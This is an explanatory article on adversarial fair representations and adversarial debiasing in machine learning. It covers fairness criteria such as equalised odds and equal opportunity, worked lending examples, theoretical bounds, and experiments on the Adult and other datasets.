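# Adversarial fair representations for equalised odds and equal opportunity

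## What is an adversarial fair representation, and which criteria can it aim at?

An adversarial fair representation is an encoding of personal data that hides a sensitive attribute, such as sex or race, but remains useful for prediction. Designers create one by training two neural networks against each other. The encoder turns each person's record into a list of numbers, and the adversary is trained to predict the sensitive attribute from those numbers. The encoder is trained to make the adversary's predictions inaccurate. The first versions of the technique date from the mid-2010s. It belongs to fair machine learning, which studies how automated decisions in areas such as credit, employment and criminal justice treat different groups.

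The usual setting has two parties. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) describes a data owner who sells data to a prediction vendor, who trains a classifier on the data and sells its outputs. In online advertising, for example, the vendor sells predictions about who will like which product. The vendor may care only about accuracy, or may even want to discriminate, and the owner doesn't control how the vendor trains the classifier. However, the owner can sell encoded records instead of the raw data.

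Deleting the column for sex or race does not work well, because a classifier can pick up much of the same information from other columns. The adversary in effect detects this remaining information, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) call redundant encodings in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*.

X is a person's record, and A is the sensitive attribute, which here is either 0 or 1. The label Y is the recorded outcome (1 if the person repaid a loan, 0 if not), and Ŷ is the classifier's prediction of Y. The encoder f produces the representation Z = f(X), and the vendor's classifier g produces Ŷ = g(Z). A group's base rate is the share of its members with Y = 1. The true positive rate is the share of people with Y = 1 who get Ŷ = 1, and the false positive rate is the share of people with Y = 0 who get Ŷ = 1.

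### The criteria, computed on one example

Suppose a lender's classifier judges 100 applicants from each of two groups. The numbers are invented.

| | Group A = 0 | Group A = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved (true positives) | 40 | 16 |
| Would repay, refused (false negatives) | 10 | 4 |
| Would default, approved (false positives) | 5 | 8 |
| Would default, refused (true negatives) | 45 | 72 |

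The base rates are 50% and 20%.

Demographic parity means equal selection rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

The lender approves 45% of the first group and 24% of the second, so the criterion fails by 21 percentage points. This criterion is most commonly called statistical parity, and *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) also lists the names equal acceptance rate, group fairness and benchmarking.

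Equalised odds means equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

Here the true positive rates are 40/50 and 16/20, both 80%, and the false positive rates are 5/50 and 8/80, both 10%, so equalised odds holds exactly. Equal opportunity requires the same equality for only one value of y, usually the favourable one, so it holds too.

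Predictive parity looks at the table from the other side. Among the people whom the classifier approves, the same share should turn out to be good risks in each group:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 1)

The shares are 40/45 (89%) and 16/24 (67%), so the lender fails this criterion. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) uses a stricter version that also compares the share of refusals that were correct, which is 82% and 95% in this example.

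Calibration within groups applies to a score S between 0 and 1 rather than to a yes or no. Among people with score s, a fraction s should have the positive outcome, whichever group they belong to:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s, for every s and for both groups a

Suppose the lender gives a score of 0.81 to everyone it approves and 0.11 to everyone it refuses. These scores are correct for the 200 applicants as a whole, since 56 of the 69 approved and 14 of the 131 refused would repay. But they are wrong within each group, where the fractions who would repay are 0.89 and 0.67 among the approved, and 0.18 and 0.05 among the refused.

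Accuracy parity means equal overall error:

P(Ŷ ≠ Y | A = 0) = P(Ŷ ≠ Y | A = 1)

The classifier errs on 15% of the first group and 12% of the second, even though it satisfies equalised odds. A group's overall error rate is an average of its false negative rate (20% for both groups here) and its false positive rate (10%), weighted by the group's base rate. Hardt and colleagues remark that equalised odds makes accuracy equally high in all groups. This is therefore true of each error rate separately, but not in general of the overall error rate.

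So one classifier passes two of the six tests and fails four. Some of this disagreement is unavoidable when base rates differ; equalised odds, for instance, is known to conflict with calibration. None of the six alone defines fairness. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, treats such formulas as candidates that may capture part of what some people consider fair in a given context, which seems the right way to read them.

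### Why error rates came in

Early work on fair representations aimed at demographic parity. Hardt and colleagues thought demographic parity had two flaws, so they proposed equalised odds and equal opportunity. The lender's table illustrates both flaws.

First, demographic parity permits careless treatment of one group. The lender could approve 45 good risks from the first group and 45 applicants drawn at random from the second, of whom about nine would repay. Approval rates would match, but the true positive rates would be 90% and 45%. This can happen without malice when the lender has little training data on the second group and so predicts poorly there.

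Demographic parity can also forbid a perfect prediction. If 50% of one group and 20% of the other would repay, a lender who foresaw every default would approve the groups at those rates and violate the criterion by 30 points. Equalised odds always permits the perfect predictor, because its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in every group. The criterion requires that Ŷ be independent of A given Y, so predictions may differ between groups only as far as outcomes do. Hardt and colleagues also argue that equalised odds gives the decision maker a reason to collect better data about the group on which a classifier performs worst, because that group limits what the classifier can achieve under the criterion. Their own method leaves training unchanged and imposes the criteria afterwards, with group-specific thresholds.

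Hardt and colleagues acknowledged a weakness in their criteria, which use only the joint distribution of A, Y and the prediction. That distribution can be identical in two situations that most people would judge differently. In one, the most accurate score uses a feature such as the language spoken at home, which reveals group membership but has no bearing on repayment within a group, so using it looks like profiling. In the other, the most accurate score is the applicant's wealth, which determines repayment and happens to differ between groups. Hardt and colleagues constructed numerical versions of the two cases in which labels, groups and best scores have the same joint distribution. The best score violates equalised odds in both cases, and no other test based only on those three quantities can tell them apart.

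Papers differ on which label value equal opportunity conditions on. Hardt and colleagues use Y = 1, which compares true positive rates. Madras and colleagues call the choice domain-specific and use Y = 0, which compares false positive rates, but they condition on Y = 1 in the slides for their conference talk, *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferrable Representations* (2018). Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, write out both versions and measure them separately. The choice can change the measured gap. If the lender approved 16 future defaulters from the second group instead of 8, the gap would be 10 points on the Y = 0 version but still zero on the Y = 1 version.

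### What an encoding can secure

A data owner does not choose the vendor's classifier, so a representation Z can by itself guarantee only the criteria that hold for every function g(Z). Demographic parity holds for every g(Z) if Z is independent of A, and *Fair Sufficient Representation Learning* (2025) defines a fair representation by this independence. Equalised odds holds for every g(Z) if Z is independent of A given Y, and equal opportunity does if Z is independent of A among people with one value of Y.

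When base rates differ, no encoding Z can guarantee predictive parity, calibration or accuracy parity for all classifiers, because a vendor can always ignore Z and approve everybody. In the lender's example, 50% of the approved applicants in one group and 20% in the other would then repay, so predictive parity would fail. Accuracy parity would fail too, because the accuracies would be the same two percentages. Giving everybody the same score would break calibration, since one score cannot match both repayment rates. A designer may still pursue any of these criteria for a particular classifier.

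### The original method

*Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (Edwards and Storkey, 2016) introduced the method that later work modifies. The method aims at demographic parity and uses up to four networks. An encoder maps X to Z, a classifier predicts Y from Z, and an adversary, h, takes Z and outputs a probability that A = 1. An optional decoder reconstructs X from Z, which keeps general information in the encoding for tasks not yet specified.

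Three quantities enter the objective. C is the average squared error of the decoder's reconstruction. E is the classifier's cross-entropy loss, a standard penalty that grows as the classifier puts less probability on the correct label. D measures the adversary's success, and is the average over people of

A · log h(Z) + (1 − A) · log(1 − h(Z))

D is the adversary's negative cross-entropy, so it is never above zero, and a higher value means a better adversary. If the two groups are of equal size and the encoding contains no information about A, the adversary's best option is to output ½ for everyone, which gives D = log ½, about −0.69. An adversary that assigned probability 0.9 to the correct group every time would reach about −0.11.

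The full objective is a weighted sum,

L = αC + βD + γE

and the training problem is to minimise L over the parameters of the encoder, decoder and classifier while maximising it over those of the adversary. Problems of this form are called minimax problems. The weights α, β and γ set the balance between keeping information, hiding A and predicting Y. Without C and E the problem would have a worthless solution, an encoder that maps everyone to the same point. A designer with one fixed task in mind can set α to zero and drop the decoder. With no prediction task at all, γ can be zero, as in a second experiment in which Edwards and Storkey removed text overlaid on photographs of faces.

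D is linked to demographic parity because any yes-or-no classifier on Z could also serve as a guess at group membership. The gap between the classifier's selection rates in the two groups therefore cannot exceed the gap that the best possible guesser achieves. Edwards and Storkey prove this for the best guesser within a class of functions that contains the classifier. In practice, training does not guarantee that the adversary it produces is the best.

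Training the adversary to its optimum after every change to the encoder would take too much computation. Edwards and Storkey instead alternate between small random batches of data, adjusting the adversary's parameters to raise L on one batch and all the other parameters to lower it on the next. They call the procedure a heuristic and offer no proof that it converges. It is also delicate, because the encoder receives only weak gradients (the derivatives used to update it) when the adversary is too strong, and uninformative ones when the adversary is too weak. They tried freezing the adversary when its accuracy rose above, say, 90% and freezing the encoder when that accuracy fell below 60%, which sometimes helped.

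Many later systems replace the alternation with a device called gradient reversal. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, introduced it for a different purpose, namely to make a classifier trained on one kind of data (reviews of books, say) work on another (reviews of kitchen appliances). Their work also inspired the fairness method of Edwards and Storkey. The device is a layer between encoder and adversary. When data flow forward through the network, the layer leaves them unchanged. When gradients flow back, it multiplies them by −1. Write L_Y for the classifier's loss, L_A for the adversary's loss, θ for the encoder's parameters, μ for the step size and λ for the weight on hiding A. The encoder's update is then

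θ ← θ − μ (∂L_Y/∂θ − λ ∂L_A/∂θ)

The minus sign inside the bracket trains the encoder to make A harder to predict, whereas a plus sign, as in ordinary training with two tasks, would train it to make A easier to predict. The adversary still takes a normal step to reduce L_A, so standard software can update all the networks in one pass. Beutel and colleagues brought the layer into fairness research.

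### First results, and the datasets

Edwards and Storkey tested their method on two datasets. The first was Adult, with sex as the sensitive attribute. The second held about 100,000 US hospital records, and the task was to predict whether a patient would be readmitted, with race (Caucasian or not) as the sensitive attribute. They compared their method with an earlier one, Learning Fair Representations, which assigns people to clusters that reveal as little as possible about A. For each method, they drew 100 random hyperparameter settings and chose the best on validation data, then repeated this on five random splits. The score was accuracy minus t times the gap in selection rates, with t ranging from 0 to 3.

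The adversarial method had the better average score at every t on both datasets. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero at most values of t on Adult, and up to about t = 2 on the hospital data. On Adult, giving the adversary more weight by raising β relative to γ reduced the gap in selection rates at first, but further increases changed little. This was a respectable start, but it was narrow because the method had only one competitor, the predictor was a logistic regression trained together with the encoder rather than by an independent vendor, and demographic parity was the only fairness measure.

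Adult is still the standard test dataset. It contains 48,842 people from the 1994 Current Population Survey, a US household survey, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) points out that this threshold lay at the 88th percentile of income for Black Americans and the 89th for women, so few members of either group have a positive label. It also reports that the size of fairness violations and the effect of remedies change markedly when the threshold moves.

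The COMPAS dataset is named after a commercial tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica compiled it to audit the tool for racial bias, using defendants the tool scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) found Adult in 118 of the articles they surveyed and COMPAS in 81. They warn that the COMPAS label records re-arrest within two years, which depends on where and whom the police arrest as well as on who offends.

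Heritage Health contains insurance claims and physician records for more than 60,000 patients. Madras and colleagues use it to predict whether a patient's Charlson index is above zero. The index measures a patient's other illnesses and indicates the risk of death over the next several years. The sensitive attribute is age, split at 70.

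## Why is hiding group membership not enough to equalise error rates?

If an encoding Z is independent of A, every classifier built on it satisfies demographic parity. Kairouz, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models*, prove this from the data-processing inequality, which states that no computation on Z can add information about A that Z lacks. But when base rates differ between groups, hiding A completely makes the error rates of any useful classifier differ between groups too, even if the classifier starts from a ranking with no mistakes.

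### A perfect ranking with unequal error rates

Suppose the lender has 100 applicants in each group, of whom 50 in the first and 20 in the second would repay. Suppose also that the encoder can rank everyone who would repay above everyone who would default in the same group. It replaces each record with the applicant's rank within their group, from 1 to 100. Every rank occurs exactly once in each group, so Z is independent of A and the best adversary predicts A no better than chance. The vendor then approves everyone ranked 35 or higher.

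| | Group A = 0 | Group A = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 35 | 20 |
| Would repay, refused | 15 | 0 |
| Would default, approved | 0 | 15 |
| Would default, refused | 50 | 65 |
| True positive rate | 70% | 100% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 18.75% |
| Overall error | 15% | 15% |

Both groups have a selection rate of 35%, and their overall error rates are equal. But the lender's mistakes in the first group are all refusals of people who would have repaid, while those in the second are all loans to people who will default. No cut-off equalises both the true and false positive rates unless it approves nobody or everybody. Approving the top 20 makes both false positive rates zero, but the true positive rates are 40% in the first group and 100% in the second. Approving the top 50 makes both true positive rates 100%, but the false positive rates are 0% in the first group and 37.5%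 in the second.

The reason lies in how a selection rate is made up. Write p₀ and p₁ for the two base rates, t₀ and t₁ for the true positive rates, and f₀ and f₁ for the false positive rates. The first group's selection rate is p₀t₀ + (1 − p₀)f₀, and likewise for the second. Subtracting one from the other and rearranging gives

selection gap = p₀(t₀ − t₁) + (1 − p₀)(f₀ − f₁) + (p₀ − p₁)(t₁ − f₁)

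*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) uses a more general form of this identity, which compares whole distributions of scores. The first two terms of the identity come from unequal error rates. The last comes from unequal base rates, and it grows as the classifier gets better at telling good risks from bad. In the example it is 0.30 × 0.8125, or about 24 percentage points in favour of the first group. Demographic parity requires the three terms to sum to zero, so the error rates must differ enough to cancel those 24 points. Here the first two terms contribute −15 and −9 points.

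### Zhao and Gordon's bound

Hiding A also costs accuracy. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a lower limit on the cost. Write Err₀ and Err₁ for the two groups' overall error rates, and d(Z₀, Z₁) for the total variation distance between the groups' encodings, which is the largest difference in probability that the two groups give to any event. The distance is 0 if the encodings have the same distribution in both groups and 1 if they never overlap. For every classifier on Z,

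Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ |p₀ − p₁| − d(Z₀, Z₁)

The proof takes three steps. Let s₀ and s₁ be the selection rates. Within a group, the selection rate can differ from the base rate only because of mistakes, so |p₀ − s₀| ≤ Err₀ and |p₁ − s₁| ≤ Err₁. By the triangle inequality, the distance from p₀ to p₁ is no longer than the route through s₀ and s₁:

|p₀ − p₁| ≤ |p₀ − s₀| + |s₀ − s₁| + |s₁ − p₁| ≤ Err₀ + |s₀ − s₁| + Err₁

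Finally, "the classifier approves this encoding" is an event, so the selection gap |s₀ − s₁| cannot exceed d(Z₀, Z₁). Replacing the gap with this distance and rearranging gives the bound.

The lender's ranking meets the bound exactly, because the base-rate gap is 30 points, the distance is zero and the two groups' error rates of 15% add up to 30%. Every cut-off between 20 and 50 also meets it, since each step down the ranking corrects one mistake in the first group and adds one in the second, leaving the total at 30%. At a cut-off of 50, the first group has no errors and the second has an error rate of 30%. If the second group made up 5% of applicants, the lender's overall error rate would be 1.5%. Zhao and Gordon point out that their bound counts both groups equally because a small overall error is compatible with a large one in a minority. At least one group must have an error rate of half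 the bound or more.

In the journal version of the same paper, Zhao and Gordon (2022) show that the bound is tight. Given the most accurate possible classifier for each group, they construct a randomised classifier that satisfies demographic parity with the smallest possible total error. For more than two groups, the limit has no closed formula, but it can be computed with a linear program.

In their 2019 paper, Zhao and Gordon ran an experiment on the Adult dataset, with sex as the sensitive attribute. They trained a network with three hidden layers and attached a label-blind adversary, which receives the encoding but not Y, to the last hidden layer. They then increased the adversary's weight in the objective.

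| Adversary's weight | Overall error | Sum of the groups' errors | Difference between the groups' errors | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.115 | 0.189 |
| 0.1 | 0.159 | 0.278 | 0.116 | 0.190 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.106 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.106 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.112 | 0.028 |

The selection gap nearly vanished, the summed error rose, and the difference between the groups' errors hardly changed. The direction of these changes agrees with the theory, but the bound accounts for little of their size. The base rates in this dataset are 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women. With a selection gap of 0.028, the middle step of the proof requires a summed error of at least about 0.17, and the network exceeded that even without an adversary because a census record does not determine income. Reducing the gap to 0.032 added 0.020 to the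 summed error, whereas reducing it by a further 0.004 added another 0.065. A designer who looked only at the bound would therefore misjudge both the initial error and how much the final reduction would add to it.

### Hiding A among people with the same label

Equalised odds compares people who share a label, so the encoding should hide A among people who share a label. The new target is that Z be independent of A given Y. For every set S of encodings, and for y = 0 and y = 1,

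P(Z ∈ S | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Z ∈ S | A = 1, Y = y)

If the encoding Z has the same distribution in both groups within each label class, any classifier on Z satisfies equalised odds. A classifier approves some set of encodings. Among people who would repay, both groups fall into that set with the same probability, so the true positive rates are equal. The same holds among people who would default, so the false positive rates are equal too. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, prove this by showing that, within each label class, the gap between the groups' approval rates cannot exceed the total variation distance between the distributions of their encodings.

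The two targets can conflict. Suppose an encoder sends each of the lender's applicants to 1 if they would repay and 0 if they would default. This encoding meets the new target, since everyone with the same label has the same encoding, but it does not hide A. Of the 70 applicants encoded as 1, 50 belong to the first group, and of the 130 encoded as 0, 80 belong to the second, so an adversary can guess group membership correctly for 65% of applicants. An encoder trained against an adversary that does not see the label would have to make the encodings of repayers and defaulters less distinct. The distance between the groups' encodings is 0.30, equal to the base-rate gap, so Zhao and Gordon's bound is zero.

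The new target conditions on the label, so the data owner's guarantee is narrower and covers only the task that the label describes, as Kairouz and colleagues remark.

### An adversary trained on one label value

A designer can pursue equal opportunity, which is half of equalised odds, without changing the networks. Beutel and colleagues did this in 2017 by training the adversary only on people with Y = 1. The encoder is then trained to hide A only among those people. At the optimum, Z is independent of A given Y = 1, which is enough for equal opportunity.

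Their example is a system that flags dangerous content and should not be biased by topic. If the adversary sees only harmless content, the encoder learns to remove signs of the topic from harmless posts but may keep topic-specific signs of danger, such as particular slurs. An adversary that sees both harmless and dangerous content would push the encoder to discard those signs too.

The method does not constrain the false positive rate. A lender could approve everyone who would repay, none of the first group's defaulters and 30 of the second group's 80. This would satisfy equal opportunity, but the false positive rate would be 0% for the first group and 37.5% for the second.

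Beutel and colleagues tested the idea on Adult, again with sex as the sensitive attribute. Their network had one hidden layer of 128 units, and the adversary drew on its own stream of examples, usually 2,000 of them. They varied three properties of that stream:

- the label, with only low earners, only high earners, or equal numbers of both;
- the balance of the sexes, with either equal numbers of men and women or the dataset's own proportions, which are 67% men;
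- the size, from 500 to 4,000 examples.

The results for each setting are averages over ten training runs, measured on 8,140 people. Without an adversary, accuracy was 0.8233 and the gap in selection rates was 0.1911. The gap in the share of correct predictions was 0.1076 among low earners and 0.0589 among high earners. These equal the gaps in false positive rates and true positive rates, respectively.

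The results matched the theory. Training the adversary on high earners reduced the gap among high earners most, and training it on low earners did the same for low earners. An adversary trained on both improved all three fairness measures.

Balancing the sexes strengthened the adversary's effect on every fairness measure and made results more consistent across runs, though it also lowered accuracy. In theory the balance should not matter, because an encoding that is independent of sex among high earners remains so whatever the proportion of women. But imbalance probably makes training harder. Only 15% of the high earners in the Adult dataset are women, so an adversary that always predicts "man" is right 85% of the time and gives the encoder little training signal.

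The amount of data mattered less. In most settings, 500 examples, or 1.5% of the training data, had a significant effect on the fairness measures. This is encouraging for an organisation that knows the sensitive attribute of few of its users, but the result comes from one dataset and a small network.

### When a label-blind adversary narrows the gaps anyway

Some experiments seem to contradict the argument for conditioning on Y. Kairouz and colleagues trained an encoder on the Adult dataset without using the income label. It distorted records, within a limit on total distortion, so that an adversary could not recover sex. When a classifier was then trained on the distorted records, the gap between men and women in the rate of correct predictions fell to 0.0007 among high earners and 0.0254 among low earners. The classifier was still more than 82.4% accurate, compared with about 84.5% on the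 original records. They conclude that representations designed for demographic parity can also do well on equalised odds.

The identity for the selection gap offers an explanation, because it separates the effect of unequal error rates from that of unequal base rates. Beutel and colleagues' network without an adversary had a selection gap of about 19 points. If men had the higher approval rate among both high and low earners, which seems likely, unequal error rates account for about 9 of those points and unequal base rates for the other 10. An adversary that removes roughly half of the gap may therefore leave the error rates almost equal. If it continues to full parity, it has to make them unequal again, in the opposite direction, unless the classifier is so weak that its true and false positive rates nearly coincide. A label-blind adversary can therefore pass close to equalised odds on its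 way to demographic parity. Nothing in its objective stops it there, so the designer can find the right adversary weight only by measuring error rates on labelled data.

Results on text are similarly mixed. In *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2022) observe that most work on removing bias from language models is motivated by equal opportunity, but the standard adversary does not use the label. They tested this label-blind adversary on two tasks, using a fairness score that reaches 100 when true positive rates are equal across groups in every class. The first task was to predict the sentiment of tweets, with groups defined by whether the tweet resembled African American or Standard American English. The adversary raised the fairness score from 61 to 93, while accuracy fell from 72% to 68%. The second was to predict which of 28 professions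 a person had from a short biography, with four groups defined by gender and economic status. The fairness score rose only from 56 to 62, while accuracy fell from 82% to 77%.

### Can balanced data replace a conditional adversary?

The trouble in the lender's example came from unequal base rates, so a designer might remove the inequality from the training data and keep the label-blind adversary. Zhao and Gordon suggest weighting examples to balance the base rates in future work. *Balancing out Bias* (2021) describes two ways of making A and Y independent in a training set. One weights each example in inverse proportion to how often its combination of label and group occurs. The other discards examples at random until every combination has as many examples as the rarest one. Beutel and colleagues came close to this design when they trained an adversary on equal numbers of men and women and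 of high and low earners.

Balancing does reveal the unequal error rates in the original example. After weighting, half of each group would repay and half would default. The lender's policy of approving the top 35 then has weighted selection rates of 35% in the first group and 59% in the second, a difference the adversary can use to tell the groups apart.

Independence on the balanced data is also necessary for the new target. The weights depend only on A and Y, so they do not change the distribution of Z among people with the same A and Y. If that distribution is the same in both groups for each label, mixing the two labels in equal parts gives both groups the same overall distribution of Z. Z is then independent of A on the weighted data.

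However, the condition is not sufficient. With both base rates at one half, the last term of the identity disappears and leaves

weighted selection gap = ½(t₀ − t₁) + ½(f₀ − f₁)

The differences in true positive and false positive rates can cancel. Suppose the encoder outputs a single digit, 1 for "approve" and 0 for "refuse". In the first group, it outputs 1 for 45 of the 50 people who would repay and 5 of the 50 who would default. In the second group, it outputs 1 for 14 of the 20 who would repay and 24 of the 80 who would default. The true positive rates are 90% and 70%, and the false positive rates are 10% and 30%. On the weighted data, half of each group gets a 1, so Z is independent of A and the adversary can't predict A from Z better than chance. Yet the encoding is worse at assessing the second group. This kind of careless assessment led Hardt and colleagues to propose equalised odds,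 and an adversary that also received Y would detect it.

The possible cancellation shrinks as the labels become easier to predict. In *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020) study the same problem for a classifier that must work on two kinds of data, such as synthetic and real images, in which the labels occur in different proportions. They prove that matching the encodings after reweighting is sufficient if people (or images) with different labels never share a region of the encoding space, because a deficit in one class then cannot offset a surplus in the other.

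They also prove an approximate version. For two groups with balanced labels and perfectly matched encodings, the distance between the groups within each label class is at most twice the sum of the two groups' error rates under any classifier on Z. If a classifier errs on 2% of each group, approval rates for people with the same label can differ by at most 8 points between the groups. At 20% each, the limit is 80 points, which is almost no guarantee. Adult is much closer to the second case, since Zhao and Gordon's network misclassified 15.7% of people before they added an adversary.

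## What happens when the adversary also sees the true label?

An adversary that receives the true label can target equalised odds, because the label already accounts for the group differences that equalised odds permits. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, built a training method on this idea, called adversarial debiasing. The method trains one classifier, the predictor, and the adversary receives the predictor's output instead of an encoding Z. The designer chooses the criterion by choosing the adversary's inputs:

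- for demographic parity, the adversary receives Ŷ alone;
- for equalised odds, it receives Ŷ and Y;
- for equal opportunity, it receives Ŷ alone and trains only on people with Y = y, as in Beutel and colleagues' method.

Here Ŷ is the predictor's output probability, since a yes-or-no decision would give the predictor no usable gradient. If this probability is independent of A given Y, equalised odds holds at any threshold the lender applies to everyone.

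The predictor usually receives A as an input, although the method does not require it. In a small simulation, Zhang and colleagues trained a logistic regression on two inputs: A, and a noisy measurement that was on average one point higher in one group. Without an adversary, both inputs had a weight of 0.7. With an adversary for demographic parity, the measurement had a weight of 0.6 and A had a weight of −0.6, which cancelled the difference between the groups that would have remained if A had been deleted.

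### How much the prediction can reveal

The argument for the method compares the lowest loss the adversary can reach when it sees the prediction with the lowest it can reach when it doesn't.

Let p(a | ŷ, y) be the true share of group a among people with prediction ŷ and label y, and let r(a | ŷ, y) be the probability that the adversary gives to that group. The adversary's average cross-entropy loss on these people is

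−Σₐ p(a | ŷ, y) log r(a | ŷ, y) = −Σₐ p(a | ŷ, y) log p(a | ŷ, y) + Σₐ p(a | ŷ, y) log [p(a | ŷ, y) / r(a | ŷ, y)]

The first term on the right is the entropy of A among these people, which measures how uncertain their group membership is and which the adversary cannot change. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far r is from p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when r equals p. Averaged over all predictions and labels, the best adversary's loss is therefore the conditional entropy H(A | Ŷ, Y). *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (2021) uses the same identity to estimate information with neural networks.

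An adversary that received only Y could reach H(A | Y) at best. The difference between the two losses is the conditional mutual information,

I(A; Ŷ | Y) = H(A | Y) − H(A | Ŷ, Y)

This difference is also the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between p(a | ŷ, y) and p(a | y). It is zero only if the two distributions agree for every prediction and label that occur, which means Ŷ and A are independent given Y. So if the best possible adversary gains nothing from the prediction, equalised odds holds. *FR-Train* (2020) proves the corresponding theorem for its own adversary and notes that restricting it to Y = 1 gives equal opportunity.

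Two of the lender's classifiers from earlier show the difference the label makes. The first, which approves 80% of good risks and 10% of defaulters in each group, satisfies equalised odds. The second, which approves the top 35 applicants in each group, satisfies demographic parity. The table gives the best adversary's loss, using natural logarithms.

| | Without the prediction | With the equalised-odds classifier's prediction | With the demographic-parity classifier's prediction |
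|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary without Y | 0.693 | 0.668 | 0.693 |
| Adversary with Y | 0.642 | 0.642 | 0.574 |

If the adversary doesn't see the true label, the first classifier's predictions help it guess an applicant's group, so training would alter a classifier that already satisfies equalised odds. Once it sees the label, only the second classifier's predictions help it, because that classifier's mistakes in one group are all refusals of applicants who would have repaid, and in the other are all approvals of bad loans.

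The label-aware adversary does better than chance even against a perfectly fair predictor, because Y alone gives information about A when base rates differ. Designers monitoring training should therefore compare the adversary's loss with H(A | Y), here 0.642, rather than with 0.693, the loss from a 50/50 guess.

### The predictor's update

The adversary takes ordinary gradient steps to reduce its loss L_A. The predictor's update is less usual. Let g be the gradient of the predictor's own loss L_P with respect to its weights W, and let h be the gradient of L_A with respect to the same weights. With step size η, the update is

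W ← W − η (g − proj_h g − αh)

The first term improves the predictions. The last makes A harder to predict, and the designer sets its strength α. These two terms alone would be the gradient-reversal update described earlier, with α in place of λ. The middle term subtracts the projection of g onto h, which is the part of g that lies along h:

proj_h g = [(g · h) / (h · h)] h

The projection matters when a feature that helps to predict Y also reveals A. Suppose g = (2, 3), h = (1, 0) and α = 1. Without the projection, the bracket is (1, 3). For a small step, the predictor's loss falls by about 11η, but the adversary's loss also falls by about η, so the update helps the adversary. With the projection, the bracket is (−1, 3). The predictor's loss falls by only about 7η, but the adversary's loss rises by about η.

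In general, g − proj_h g is perpendicular to h, so to first order it doesn't change the adversary's loss. The last term then raises that loss by ηα times the squared length of h, whatever g is. This holds only for the adversary's current weights, and the adversary's next update can lower its loss again. When improving the predictions would also help hide A, the projection removes that benefit too.

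Celis and Keswani (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Learning for Fair Classification*, tested the projection by training with and without it. They aimed for demographic parity, measured as the lower group's selection rate divided by the higher group's. They used the Adult dataset and several copies whose income labels they changed to correlate more strongly with sex. Training with the projection always gave the higher ratio. Without it, ordinary gradient descent reached a high ratio in the first iterations, but the ratio then fell quickly.

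Their explanation is that when label and group are strongly aligned, g and h are too, so the pull towards accuracy outweighs α. This supports using the projection, but their adversary differed in design from Zhang and colleagues' and did not target error rates.

### What the guarantee assumes

The entropy argument describes a finished model in which the best adversary gains nothing. Zhang and colleagues also prove that training leads to such a model, under four assumptions:

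- the adversary's loss is smooth, convex in the adversary's weights and concave in the predictor's;
- some setting of the predictor's weights gives everyone the same output;
- some setting of the adversary's weights ignores the prediction and is optimal when the prediction carries no information;
- both networks converge.

The proof compares the adversary's loss at convergence with the loss it would have if it ignored the prediction. If the loss at convergence were higher, convexity would move the adversary towards ignoring the prediction. If the predictor could raise the adversary's loss by moving towards a constant output, concavity would move it that way. Neither can still be moving at convergence, so the two losses must be equal.

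Zhang and colleagues concede in a footnote that most uses of neural networks violate these assumptions, but defend the assumptions as necessary for any proof. They also say that convergence is hard to guarantee in theory and in practice. Celis and Keswani prove a rate of convergence for their version, but they too assume that the adversary's loss is concave. *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization* (2021) later relaxed the requirement on the predictor by proving convergence for a related minimax objective while assuming concavity only on the maximising side.

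The adversary's form also limits the guarantee. Zhang and colleagues say the method works unmodified for a continuous A, such as age. Grari, Charpentier and Detyniecki (2022) disagree in *A Fair Pricing Model via Adversarial Learning*. An adversary for a continuous attribute commonly minimises squared error, so it learns only the average of A for each prediction and label. Suppose a car insurer charges high premiums to the youngest and oldest drivers and low premiums to everyone else with the same claims. The average age could be the same at both premiums, in which case seeing the premium would not reduce the adversary's error, even though premiums depend on age.

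Zhang and colleagues' proof extends to an adversary that models the whole distribution of A. They acknowledge that a linear least-squares adversary rules out only a linear relationship. They used one in an experiment on word analogies, where the attribute was a word's position along a direction from male to female words. For "he is to she as doctor is to", the three closest completions were originally nurse, nanny and fiancée. After training they were nurse, obstetrician and pediatrician.

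### The experiment on Adult

In their main test, Zhang and colleagues predicted income on the Adult dataset, aiming for equalised odds with sex as the sensitive attribute. The predictor was a logistic regression. The adversary first transformed the predictor's probability into s, using a learned parameter that could push s close to 0 or 1 to imitate a yes-or-no decision. It then predicted sex from a weighted sum of s, sY and s(1 − Y), plus a constant b, where Y is the true label.

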